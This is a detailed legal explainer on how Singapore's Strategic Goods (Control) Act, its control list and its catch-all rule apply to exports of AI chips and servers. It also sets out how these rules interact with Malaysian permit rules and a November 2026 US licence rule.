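# Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act and shipments of AI chips

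## The Strategic Goods (Control) Act and the international lists it follows

The Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 ("the Act") regulates the movement of arms, and of commercial goods with military or weapons uses, out of Singapore or through its ports. It came into force on 1 January 2003, and Singapore Customs administers it. The Act covers goods on a control list that follows the common lists of four multilateral regimes, which are groups of states that agree on which goods their members should control. Singapore does not enforce unilateral controls, which are restrictions that another country imposes on its own authority.

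The difference matters for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, and for AI servers, which hold several such chips, because the United States restricts many of these unilaterally. In November 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, announced a licence requirement for advanced semiconductors going to Singapore and four other countries, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Two Singapore ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and US authorities. Xinhua's account of their statement mentions no matching Singapore control, and the US rule does not by itself put any chip on Singapore's list.

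Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states that "Singapore does not enforce unilateral sanctions imposed by foreign jurisdictions." The same answer warns that foreign authorities may still act against companies in Singapore, and advises those companies to take other countries' export controls into account. Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* lists assuming that a licence exemption abroad also applies in Singapore as a common offence. A shipment may therefore need both a US licence and a Singapore permit.

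Singapore still does not welcome evasion of foreign rules. Chambers and Partners' *Singapore Customs Circular Highlights Compliance Expectations for Advanced Semiconductors and AI Technologies* describes an April 2025 circular that set out what Singapore expects of companies that handle advanced chips, amid growing attention to US controls. Six months later, Singapore Customs promised in its *Advisory* (2025) to act against companies that misdeclare goods to evade export controls that apply to them. So a trader who ships an unlisted chip in breach of a US rule does not breach the Act for that reason alone, but one who lies about the shipment may well break another Singapore law.

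### What the Act is for and what Singapore Customs does

The long title of the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002) refers to strategic goods, and to goods and technology that could help someone develop, produce or acquire weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to deliver them. Strategic goods are military goods and dual-use goods (those with both a non-military use and a military or weapons use). The Act's stated purpose does not include keeping a commercial lead in AI or denying a rival state computing power. The Act predates United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery from non-state actors. Singapore Customs now cites the resolution when it explains the controls to traders.

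Singapore Customs processes permit applications, registers and audits arms brokers, runs outreach for industry, and enforces the Act with the police and the Immigration & Checkpoints Authority. Its officers review documents, audit past shipments and inspect suspicious cargo at the borders and inside the free trade zones, the areas near ports and airports where goods can wait without formally entering the country. They use intelligence and risk profiling to choose which cargo to open. In one case in the Singapore Customs overview, the court fined a freight forwarder that had exported controlled military connectors without a permit and declared them as ordinary ones.

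Officers can also demand information and documents from anyone who seems able to supply them. Under section 12, in the text on Singapore Statutes Online, information given under the Act's disclosure rules can go to a foreign authority for a prosecution only if the person in control of the matter consents or the foreign offence involves strategic goods, strategic goods technology, or something usable for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their missiles. Read literally, without that consent, the section bars sharing this information for a US prosecution over a chip that is not on Singapore's control list and has no such weapons use. Other Singapore laws on legal assistance may offer another route.

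### The instruments and what each decides

The Act contains the prohibitions, the offences and the powers of officers, but no list of goods. Under section 4A, the responsible minister publishes the list as an order in the Government Gazette. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) calls the minister's ministry the Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry (METI); until 2026 it was the Ministry of Trade and Industry. The current list is the Strategic Goods (Control) Order 2025, and the first question about any shipment is whether the goods match one of its entries.

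A separate instrument, Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Regulations* (2004), sets out the procedure. The Regulations distinguish a single-use permit, which covers one shipment, from a bulk permit, which covers many over a set period. Two schedules specify the goods that ordinarily need a permit even when they only pass through Singapore. The Regulations and the list refer to each other, so they have to change together. The Government Gazette's *Strategic Goods (Control) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), for example, replaced the reference to the old Order with one to the new.

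A fourth instrument, the Strategic Goods (Control) (Brokering) Order 2019, specifies which listed goods a middleman may not deal in without registration. Feroz (2025), in *Updates to Singapore’s Strategic Trade Controls*, a set of slides for traders, counts 149 category codes in the main Order, while the Brokering Order includes only five. These are the military codes ML1 to ML4 and ML8, which cover guns, ammunition, bombs, missiles and explosives.

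United Nations sanctions come under a different statute. Singapore Customs applies them through the Regulation of Imports and Exports Regulations, which prohibit particular trade with particular countries whether or not the goods are on the strategic goods list. The strictest prohibition is on North Korea, with which Singapore has banned all commercial trade, including transhipment and transit, since 8 November 2017. An AI server for a North Korean buyer is therefore illegal cargo regardless of how powerful its chips are. Feroz's slide on these Regulations also lists Russia, although the Security Council has imposed no sanctions on Russia, which has a veto there. Singapore adopted that restriction itself in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, even though it declines to enforce other countries' unilateral measures.

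### The five controlled activities

The Act covers five activities involving controlled goods or technology. The table follows the statutory definitions, and the examples use a hypothetical server that meets an entry on the control list.

| Activity | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Taking goods out of Singapore by land, water or air, which includes loading them for that purpose | A distributor loads a server from its Singapore warehouse onto a lorry for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia |
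| Transhipment | Unloading goods in Singapore and loading them again to leave, under through transport documents and with no local consignee | A server arrives at Changi Airport from Taipei and continues to Jakarta on another aircraft, under one air waybill |
| Transit | Bringing goods into Singapore and out again on the same ship, aircraft or vehicle, without landing them | A container ship from Busan calls at Singapore and sails on to Mumbai with the server still on board |
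| Electronic transfer of technology | Sending controlled technology electronically from Singapore, or making it available on a computer there so that someone abroad can reach it | An engineer puts controlled production drawings for the server on a shared drive that a colleague in Vietnam can open |
| Brokering | Arranging or negotiating a contract that is likely to move goods or technology from one foreign country to another | A trader in Singapore negotiates the sale of a server that travels directly from Taiwan to India |

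A transhipment and an export can look the same at the airport, but the paperwork differs. If the transport documents show a route from one foreign place to another with no consignee in Singapore, the movement is a transhipment. If a Singapore company receives the server and later sends it on, the second leg is an export. Cargo is not brought "in transit" if it is on a foreign-registered ship or aircraft that crosses Singapore's waters or airspace without stopping, or stops only in an emergency.

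Electronic transfer applies only to information. The Act defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of goods, and counts software as technology. A transfer happens once a file "becomes accessible" to a person abroad, so sharing technical drawings with a colleague in Vietnam counts even if the colleague never opens them. Information in the public domain is exempt. Carrying such drawings out of Singapore on paper or on a laptop counts as exporting a document, which also needs a permit.

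The five activities do not include importing a listed server or selling it to another company inside Singapore. Singapore Customs' *Does the Strategic Goods (Control) Act apply to the importation* explains that a company bringing such a server into the country needs an ordinary import permit under the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act but no strategic goods permit. The US rule of November 2026 reaches further than the Act here, since it covers transfers within a country as well as exports and re-exports. Under the Act, a server could change hands several times in Singapore without needing a permit until someone loads it to leave the country.

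The trader in the brokering example, who sells a server from Taiwan to India, does not have to register even if the server is on the main control list, because the Brokering Order covers only the five military codes. The trader would need a permit only if they knew, suspected on reasonable grounds or were told by an officer that the server was meant for weapons of mass destruction. The Act therefore hardly restricts middlemen in the chip trade whose goods never pass through Singapore. Arms brokers, by contrast, must register at least 14 working days before they deal, and a Singapore court sentenced two people to 9 and 18 months in prison for brokering arms to Syria.

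### How Singapore makes its list

Singapore drafts little of its strategic goods list itself. The military part follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list. The dual-use part follows the European Union's list of dual-use items, which combines the dual-use controls of four regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and related goods and technologies), the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime (missiles), and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (nuclear goods). Using the European text gives Singapore all four sets of controls in one numbering system that exporters elsewhere already use.

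An entry's number shows which international regime it came from. Singapore Customs' *Guidebook on the Determination of Strategic Goods* gives 3A002 as an example. The 3 is the category (electronics, one of ten), the A is one of five product groups, and the first 0 marks an entry from Wassenaar. In that position, a 1 marks the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 2 the Nuclear Suppliers Group and a 3 the Australia Group, so 5A101 is a missile entry and 1C351 a chemical or biological one. Category 0 is an exception because all its goods come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

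Singapore belongs to none of the four export control regimes, according to an undated country page by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Two other documents are consistent with this. A United Nations table of Singapore's relevant memberships lists the World Customs Organisation, Interpol and several others, but no export control regime. Singapore's *National Progress Report* to the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit claims only that the country keeps its list in line with the regimes. Members of Wassenaar undertake to apply the agreed lists and to report certain transfers and refusals to one another. Singapore has no such membership obligations, and it has no seat when the members decide what to add to the lists.

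Singapore follows the multilateral lists by policy, not because the Act requires it to. Section 4A allows the minister to prescribe "any military or dual-use goods" and does not mention Wassenaar or any other regime. An advanced AI chip with both civilian and military uses would fit that definition, and the minister could list it by order, without going back to Parliament. When a chip that the US restricts is missing from Singapore's list, it is because the government has chosen to follow the multilateral lists.

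Singapore copies the international lists after they are finished, so its Orders lag behind them. The 2024 Order followed the 2023 lists, according to *Updates to Singapore’s Strategic Trade Controls* (2024), an earlier set of slides with the same title as Feroz's. According to Singapore Customs' *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control List* (2024), the government gazetted that Order on 1 August 2024 and brought it into force on 1 October. Singapore Customs' *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control Legislations* (2025) announced the 2025 Order, which follows the 2024 lists, on 1 October 2025, with effect from 1 December. The two months before each Order takes effect give traders time to reclassify their products. They may have to do this even if Customs has advised them before, because changes to the list can make older advice out of date.

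On 6 December 2026 the list in force still appears to be the 2025 Order, which reflects what the regimes had agreed by 2024. No 2026 Order has been found. The Singapore Customs overview cited the 2025 Order in July 2026, and the ten items on Singapore Customs' *News & Media* page from 15 October to 6 November include no change to the list. An Order gazetted after early October would not yet apply if the government kept to its usual two months. This evidence does not rule out a new Order between July and mid-October, but a shipper can check the Gazette for one. A year without a new list would probably not be the first. The Government Gazette's *Strategic Goods (Control) (Brokering) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025), which only updated references to the main list, records earlier amendments in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024. If those served the same purpose, Singapore issued no new list in 2022.

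## Deciding whether an AI chip or server is on Singapore's control list

Whether an AI server is on Singapore's control list depends on its technical specifications, not its end-use, according to Singapore Customs' guidebook for traders. A server therefore has the same classification whether it goes to a hospital in Jakarta or a data centre in Shanghai. The buyer's plans matter only under the catch-all control, a separate rule for goods that are not on the list.

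A trader starts with the manufacturer's data sheet. For a server, it needs to show the chip version, the number of chips, how they connect to one another and what encryption the server offers. Under the guidebook's method, the trader first checks whether the maker specially designed or modified the product for military use. If so, the military list applies. For a standard AI server, the trader turns to the dual-use list, picks out the entries that might apply and compares the specifications line by line.

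The last step is to read the exclusion notes, which can exempt an item even if it meets every specification. One of the guidebook's examples is a sheet of maraging steel, a very strong alloy usable in rockets. Its strength of 2,350 megapascals is above the 1,950 threshold in entry 1C216, but the entry excludes pieces that measure 75 millimetres or less in every dimension. The sheet's longest side is 50 millimetres, so it is not a strategic good.

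If the answer is still unclear, Singapore Customs advises asking the exporter or manufacturer, who should know the specifications. A trader can also email Customs or apply to it for a formal classification. Companies have to classify each new product they take on, and classify it again if its specifications change, such as when the same model of server comes with a different chip.

### The entries that could cover AI hardware

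Entry 3A001, in the electronics category, covers components, including some integrated circuits. It includes chips with unusual properties, such as resistance to heavy radiation or the ability to work above 125°C, which an ordinary AI chip for an air-conditioned data centre lacks. The international text of the entry also includes "neural network integrated circuits", but US officials evidently did not think this phrase covered general-purpose AI processors. The US list has long contained the same phrase, yet NVIDIA, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips, could sell its A100 to China without a licence until August 2022. Singapore Customs could interpret the phrase differently, so a cautious shipper would ask the agency.

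The main entry for servers is 4A003, in the computer category. Paragraph b covers digital computers above a certain calculation speed, and paragraph c covers electronic assemblies that combine processors to exceed the same limit. The limit is probably 70 "weighted teraflops", a unit explained below. That is the figure in the international text that Singapore follows, and Singapore Customs' *Amendments to Strategic Goods (Control) Order (SGCO)* (2025) lists no changes to the computer category in the 2025 Order. A shipper should still confirm the figure in the Order.

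Encryption can put a server on the list regardless of its speed. Entry 5A002 covers equipment that uses encryption above a set strength to keep data confidential. Almost any modern server has encryption that strong, so most cases depend on the exclusions. These cover mass-market products that customers can buy freely and install without much help, and equipment that uses encryption only for limited purposes such as checking a user's identity. An eight-chip AI server is not an obvious mass-market product, but whether an exclusion applies depends on how the maker sells the server and what its encryption does.

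Feroz lists 3A001 and 5A002 among the entries that the 2025 Order amended. A company that classified a server under the 2024 Order should check it against those two entries again. Its finding on 4A003 should still hold if the hardware is the same.

### How the list measures a computer's speed

The measure in 4A003 is Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States adopted it on 24 April 2006 in place of an older formula, according to BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). That was years before anyone built data centres full of AI chips. APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the precision scientists need to simulate weather or nuclear explosions. AI models mostly run on 16-bit, 8-bit or shorter numbers, and APP does not count those operations.

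The calculation has three steps:

1. Find each processor's peak 64-bit speed in teraflops (trillions of calculations per second).
2. Multiply it by a weight, which is 0.9 for a "vector processor" and 0.3 for any other.
3. Add up the results for all the processors that work together and share memory through hardware.

The third step excludes computers connected only by an ordinary network. Two servers on the same office network count separately, even if their software works closely together.

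The choice of weight can triple the result, and it depends on whether the chip is a vector processor. Under the international definition, a vector processor performs many calculations at once on long rows of numbers and has at least eight registers (small stores inside the processor) that each hold at least 64 numbers. NVIDIA's chips process data in groups of 32, which suggests that they are not vector processors and that 0.3 is the right weight. Customs might disagree, so it is safer to calculate the result with both weights.

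### An H100 server

NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, comes in two main versions. The SXM version is a module for servers in which fast links join the chips, and the PCIe version is a card that fits a standard slot. NVIDIA's data sheet gives two 64-bit speeds for each version, one for the chip's ordinary calculating units and a higher one for its Tensor Cores, units built for multiplying grids of numbers. The table shows the totals for eight chips if all of them count together.

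| Version and units | 64-bit teraflops per chip | Eight chips, weight 0.3 | Eight chips, weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SXM, ordinary units | 34 | 81.6 | 244.8 |
| SXM, Tensor Cores | 67 | 160.8 | 482.4 |
| PCIe, ordinary units | 26 | 62.4 | 187.2 |
| PCIe, Tensor Cores | 51 | 122.4 | 367.2 |

An eight-chip SXM server exceeds the threshold of 70 on every reading, even with the lower speed and the lower weight. Its chips can also access one another's memory through their links, so the rule on adding processors together should apply. NVIDIA's product page gives a slightly lower Tensor Core figure of 60 teraflops, but the server would still reach 144 at the lower weight. The server is therefore very probably on Singapore's list under 4A003.b. There is an exclusion for a computer that is only a minor part of other equipment, in which case its status depends on that equipment's, but a server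 sold as a server would not qualify.

The PCIe version is harder to classify. With the ordinary units and the lower weight, eight cards reach only 62.4. The Tensor Core speed seems to be the correct one, because APP is a theoretical maximum and Tensor Cores perform 64-bit additions and multiplications. Using it would put the server over the limit, but only if the cards share memory in the way the definition requires. Cards that communicate only through the server's standard slots may not share memory that way. If each card counts alone, the highest result is 45.9, from 51 teraflops at the higher weight.

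A single H100 stays under the limit in either version, since 67 teraflops at a weight of 0.9 gives 60.3. But a trader cannot safely take a server apart and ship the pieces as unlisted goods. Paragraph c of the entry could cover a circuit board that links eight SXM chips, because the board's purpose is to combine processors beyond the limit. It is less clear whether the paragraph also covers a box of loose SXM modules, so a shipper would do well to get a classification from Customs first.

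### A B300 server

The B300, a newer NVIDIA chip, is much faster than the H100 at AI work, partly because NVIDIA cut 64-bit hardware to make room. Its 64-bit speed is reportedly only about 1.3 teraflops, so eight B300s would total about 3 weighted teraflops at the lower weight and 9 at the higher one, far below 70.

An eight-chip server stays within the limit at the higher weight as long as each chip manages no more than 9.7 teraflops of 64-bit work, so the result would be the same even if the true speed were seven times the reported 1.3 teraflops. Some larger systems link 72 chips of this generation so that they share memory. At 1.3 teraflops per chip, such a system would come to about 28 at the lower weight, which is within the limit, but 84 at the higher weight, which is over it.

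So an eight-chip B300 server is probably outside 4A003, even though the older and slower H100 server is probably inside it. APP was never meant to be a control on AI, and this result makes little sense as one. The B300 server could still be on the list under 5A002 because of its encryption, and its classification remains open without the maker's details about that encryption.

### The American measure and the missing Singapore entry

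The United States controls AI chips through two entries of its own, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Both use a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP). Malaysia has adopted the same formula, which its trade ministry gives as 2 × "MacTOPS" × the bit length of the operation, summed over all the processing units on the chip (MITI, 2025). MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as chip makers' data sheets usually do already.

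Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 teraflops for the SXM version of the H100. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a model. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, about 990 teraflops, and multiplying it by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit speed gives the same TPP because it is twice as high but the numbers are half as long. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold in the US entry, which was 4,800 as BIS wrote it in 2023. The chip's 64-bit Tensor Core speed alone would give a TPP of only 4,288, below the threshold.

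TPP also applies to each chip separately, whereas APP can be added up across a whole server. A single H100 meets the American threshold, and a computer that contains it falls under 4A090. In Singapore, the same chip is under the computer limit until someone links it with others. The B300 exceeds the American threshold by a wider margin than the H100 because it is faster at low-precision work.

Singapore's list appears to have no equivalent to the US entries 3A090 and 4A090. The 2025 Order neither added nor changed entries with those numbers. It did amend 3A001, but to follow the EU's 2024 list, which has no threshold based on total processing performance (TPP). Any overlap between Singapore's and US controls on AI servers therefore comes from rules on 64-bit speed or encryption.

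The EU's 2025 list appears to include some advanced computing chips and assemblies that the multilateral regimes had not agreed to control, partly because Russia can block decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Singapore has not adopted these entries, since its current Order follows the 2024 list. The new entries may not cover the H100 or B300 anyway, because a control on advanced chips does not have to use the American threshold.

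If the EU has added items of its own, its list no longer matches those of the multilateral export control regimes, which creates a problem for Singapore's next update. The government could copy the new entries and so enforce controls the regimes have not agreed on, or leave them out and follow the European text less closely.

### The catch-all control

Goods that match no entry can still need a permit under the catch-all control if they are intended or likely to be used, in whole or in part, for a "relevant activity". The control applies to such goods when Customs has notified the shipper about them, or when the shipper knows about the use or has reasonable grounds to suspect it.

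According to Feroz, "relevant activity" covers almost everything done with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, from development and production to storage, operation and detection. For missiles that can deliver such weapons, it covers development, production, maintenance and storage. The definition does not include conventional weapons, military use in general, surveillance or the training of powerful AI models.

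In one sentence of its online overview, Singapore Customs describes the rule more broadly, stating that goods that "may be used" in relation to weapons of mass destruction are automatically controlled. Taken literally, that would cover every exported laptop. The narrower wording, "intended or likely", is the one to apply, and Customs uses it elsewhere on the same page and in its advice to traders.

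Suppose a Singapore distributor sells an eight-chip B300 server to a company in Shanghai that runs a data centre for online shops. Assume too that the server's encryption falls within an exclusion, so the server is not on the control list. The distributor has checked the buyer and found nothing that points to weapons work, and Customs has sent no notice. The catch-all control does not apply, even though the buyer is in China and the United States would restrict the sale.

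If the distributor learns that the data centre will run simulations for a nuclear weapons laboratory, the server needs a permit, even if it will mostly serve online shops. It also needs one if the distributor has good reason to suspect this, for instance because the delivery address belongs to an institute that designs nuclear missiles. A notice from Customs would also make a permit necessary, whatever the distributor believes about the buyer.

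If the buyer is an army unit that wants to train a model to recognise tanks in drone footage, the catch-all control does not apply, because this military use has no link to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them. An H100 server for the same unit would very probably need a permit, but only because of its speed at 64-bit calculations.

Data centres that rent out computing time are harder to judge, because the operator may not know what its customers will run next year, and the distributor knows even less. A known contract with a weapons laboratory would be enough to make that use "likely", but a remote chance that such a laboratory will rent the server does not seem to be. In cases between these, the distributor has to judge whether it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, and can ask Customs before it ships.

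### Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips

Malaysia has used its own catch-all power much more broadly. On 14 July 2025 it began requiring permits for the export, transhipment and transit of American-origin high-performance AI chips, although these were not on its ordinary list of strategic items. MITI's directive gives the chips a new code, 3U090, which closely resembles the American 3A090.

The definition is wide. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No 1* (2025) lists graphics processors, tensor processors, neural processors and several other types, including custom chips. An exclusion applies only to chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. A gaming chip with a TPP of 3,000 would qualify for the exclusion. A gaming chip with a TPP of 5,000 would not, and neither would a data-centre chip with a TPP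 of 3,000, although these two would need a permit only if they also met the rest of the definition.

Singapore could not easily do the same with its own catch-all control. Customs can notify a shipper that particular goods need a permit, but only for a use connected with weapons of mass destruction or missiles that can deliver them. A general notice about all American AI chips would not meet that test. The minister's power to list goods by order would be better suited to this.

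The difference matters for servers that pass through both countries. A distributor could send an unlisted B300 server from Singapore to Johor without a strategic goods permit. If the buyer later sent it on to a third country, Malaysia's rule would apply because the server contains American chips. The US licence requirement of November 2026 could already apply to the shipment to Johor, since CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026) names Malaysia among the countries covered.

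## Getting a Singapore permit and checking for a US licence

A company that wants to export a listed AI server from Singapore applies to Singapore Customs for a strategic goods permit through TradeNet, the government's electronic system for trade permits. It can apply directly or through a declaring agent, often a freight forwarder. Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control* (2026) tells traders to apply at least five working days before loading for an export or a transhipment, and at least five working days before the ship or aircraft arrives for goods in transit. If a server is due to load on Monday 14 December 2026, the application is due by Monday 7 December. Meeting the deadline does not guarantee an answer by the loading date, so a shipper with an unfamiliar buyer would be wise to apply earlier.

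The application identifies the goods by a strategic goods product code, which corresponds to their entry on the control list, and names the parties to the shipment. Customs can ask for supporting documents such as the invoice, the technical specifications and an end-user statement, in which the end-user confirms what it is buying, where the goods will be and what it will do with them. For AI servers the buyer on the invoice is often a reseller, so the statement is of little use unless it comes from the company that will run the machines. Singapore Customs lists false declarations and wrong product codes among the common offences.

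An individual permit suits a company that ships listed goods occasionally, while regular shippers can apply for a bulk permit under the Strategic Trade Scheme. With a bulk permit, a distributor that sends the same model of server to the same data centre in Johor every week would avoid 52 separate applications a year.

In return, the company has to satisfy Customs that it has an effective internal compliance programme. This means someone is responsible for classifying products, checking buyers and stopping doubtful orders, and the company trains its staff, keeps records and audits itself. A bulk permit still has conditions, and breaching the conditions of any permit can lead to a fine of up to S$50,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both.

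### Goods that only pass through Singapore

Exporting goods on the control list requires a permit, as does exporting unlisted goods covered by the catch-all control. When listed goods only pass through Singapore, the shipper also has to check two schedules to the Strategic Goods (Control) Regulations, one for transhipment and one for transit. A listed server can therefore need a permit when it leaves a Singapore warehouse but not when it stays on board a ship that calls at the port.

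An eight-chip H100 server, for example, is very probably on the control list under entry 4A003. A distributor exporting it from a Singapore warehouse needs a permit. If it flies from Taipei to Jakarta and changes aircraft at Changi, the forwarder has to check whether the transhipment schedule lists its entry. If it stays on a ship from Busan to Mumbai, the relevant schedule is the transit one.

Goods outside the transhipment schedule may still need a permit. They are generally exempt only if they stay inside a free trade zone and leave within a time limit. A forwarder who moves a server to a Singapore warehouse outside the zone may lose the exemption. If the server is consigned to a Singapore company, sending it abroad later counts as an export. The catch-all control also applies to goods passing through Singapore, so a shipper who knows that a server is going to a nuclear weapons programme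 needs a permit even if the schedules don't list it.

Singapore Customs' infographic for traders leaves out this distinction and states that exporting, transhipping or transiting strategic goods requires a permit. A trader who relies on it might apply for a permit unnecessarily, which is a less serious mistake than failing to get a required one.

### Why the US position is a separate question

A Singapore permit authorises a movement under Singapore law. US licence requirements apply separately, whether or not the shipment needs a Singapore permit. For example, a B300 server that needs no strategic goods permit can still need a US licence.

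US export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. They cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and some transfers between companies in the same foreign country. Under the "foreign direct product rule", even a chip made in Taiwan can be subject to US controls because its design or manufacture depended on US technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, confirms that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this rule for advanced chips when it rewrote other parts of its regulations in November 2026.

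A Singapore distributor can therefore need a US licence to sell a server made in Taiwan to a customer in Johor, even if no American company is involved. Singapore Customs will not refuse a permit merely because the distributor lacks the US licence, since Singapore does not enforce that requirement. But the distributor could still face a US penalty or lose access to American suppliers.

### The joint advisory of April 2025

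The Ministry of Trade and Industry and Singapore Customs addressed this problem on 4 April 2025 in Circular 01/2025 (Singapore Customs, *Joint Advisory*, 2025), sent to traders and declaring agents. They told businesses to stay informed about other countries' export controls and take them into account. They also encouraged companies to check the identity of customers and end-users, look for warning signs such as abnormal shipping routes, and consult lawyers where necessary.

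The government also wrote that it "does not condone" businesses deliberately using their association with Singapore to get around foreign controls, and that this applies to all its trading partners. The advisory, though about advanced chips and AI, therefore covers Chinese export controls as much as American ones.

The circular's threat is narrower than this disapproval. The government promised action under Singapore's laws against people who use "fraudulent or dishonest practices" to evade export controls that apply to them. The threat covers, for example, a distributor that tells its supplier a server will stay in Singapore while planning to send it to Shanghai. A distributor that openly sends an unlisted server to Shanghai without a US licence may be breaking US law, but the circular does not identify this as an offence in Singapore.

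Circular 01/2025 creates no new offence and adds no chips to the control list. It advises companies to have compliance programmes but doesn't require them, although a company must have one to get a bulk permit. A company that received the circular in 2025 would still find it hard to argue later that it had never heard of foreign chip controls, and a bank or supplier could reasonably ask whether the company follows the circular.

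### The US licence rule of November 2026

BIS released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Searching the text for "AI" returns few results because a presidential order has replaced the term with "Super Intelligence", or "SI".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau says it chose these countries because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with buyers the United States wants to exclude. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

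The US licence requirement does not apply to chips for companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company's headquarters, are in the United States, as long as the reporting conditions are met. According to Morrison Foerster, the company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips has to do the reporting. That company needs to check the rule for what to report and when before relying on the exemption. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean competitor needs one for the same servers.

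Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect may qualify for a 30-day grace period, which would end around 19 December. The grace period has conditions, and servers in a Singapore warehouse on 19 November probably don't count as on their way.

BIS also introduced a control on remote access, which applies to data centres in any country. A licence is necessary if the supplier knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, would exceed the threshold. Linked data centres can count together, so splitting the servers between two buildings does not necessarily avoid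 the licence requirement.

The control can also apply after the sale. If a Singapore data centre buys its chips for local customers and later starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company, it needs a licence then. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Singapore's Act has no comparable control on renting out computing time, since this does not by itself move goods or controlled technology out of the country.

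In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warns governments that it plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It lists possible consequences, including import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Singapore's own law does not require it to enforce the American rule, but these possible consequences give it a strong commercial reason to show that it takes evasion seriously.

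### An example: servers sold to Singapore and sent on to Malaysia

Suppose an American manufacturer sells ten eight-chip H100 servers to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells them to a second Singapore company, which exports them to a data centre in Johor. None of the companies receiving the servers has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, or in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and the data centre has no Chinese customers. The table shows the authorisations for each step.

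| Step | Singapore authorisation | US licence before 19 November 2026 | US licence from 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer ships the servers to Singapore | Ordinary import permit | None in practice | Required |
| Distributor sells them to the second Singapore company | None under the Act | None in practice | Required |
| Second company exports them to Johor | Strategic goods permit, very probably | None in practice | Required |

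The words "in practice" are needed because, before November 2026, the written rules were stricter than their enforcement. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a worldwide licence requirement to the regulations as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

An older requirement stayed in force throughout. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that exporters still needed a licence for any destination outside the United States if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. If the Johor data centre belonged to a Chinese group, the export from Singapore would therefore have needed a US licence before and after the November rule.

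If it belonged to an American cloud company instead, the sale could qualify for the new exemption even though the servers pass through a Singapore distributor. Morrison Foerster says the exemption depends on the ultimate consignee or end-user. The parties would need to know from the start who that is. A distributor that buys servers for stock, hoping to find an American customer later, could not safely count on the exemption.

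Replacing the H100 servers with B300 servers changes the Singapore column but not the US ones. The last step would need only an ordinary export permit, unless the B300 servers' encryption puts them on the control list or the catch-all control applies.

The result is also different if the servers never enter Singapore, as when a Singapore company buys them from a factory in Taiwan and has them delivered directly to India. The invoice and the company's address do not make Singapore the destination, so the new licence requirement for Singapore should not apply. The sale would not ordinarily need a Singapore permit either. US controls based on the buyer or its intended use could still apply.

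### Singapore's response

The Singapore government neither adopted nor openly opposed the American rule. *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* (Elangovan, 2026) reports a joint statement in which two ministries said they were exploring with US authorities "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". On 17 November Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, met Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US agency BIS, and they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for that access.

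On the same day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but can facilitate American checks on companies there (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). It had done so in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company. This arrangement lets US officials look for breaches of US law without making those breaches offences in Singapore.

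Wong expected the new rule to reduce transhipment somewhat and thought Singapore could manage the loss. The government was more worried about chips for companies and data centres in Singapore. This fits its emphasis on "trusted access", because local data centres have few good substitutes for advanced American chips, whereas a port can replace some lost cargo.

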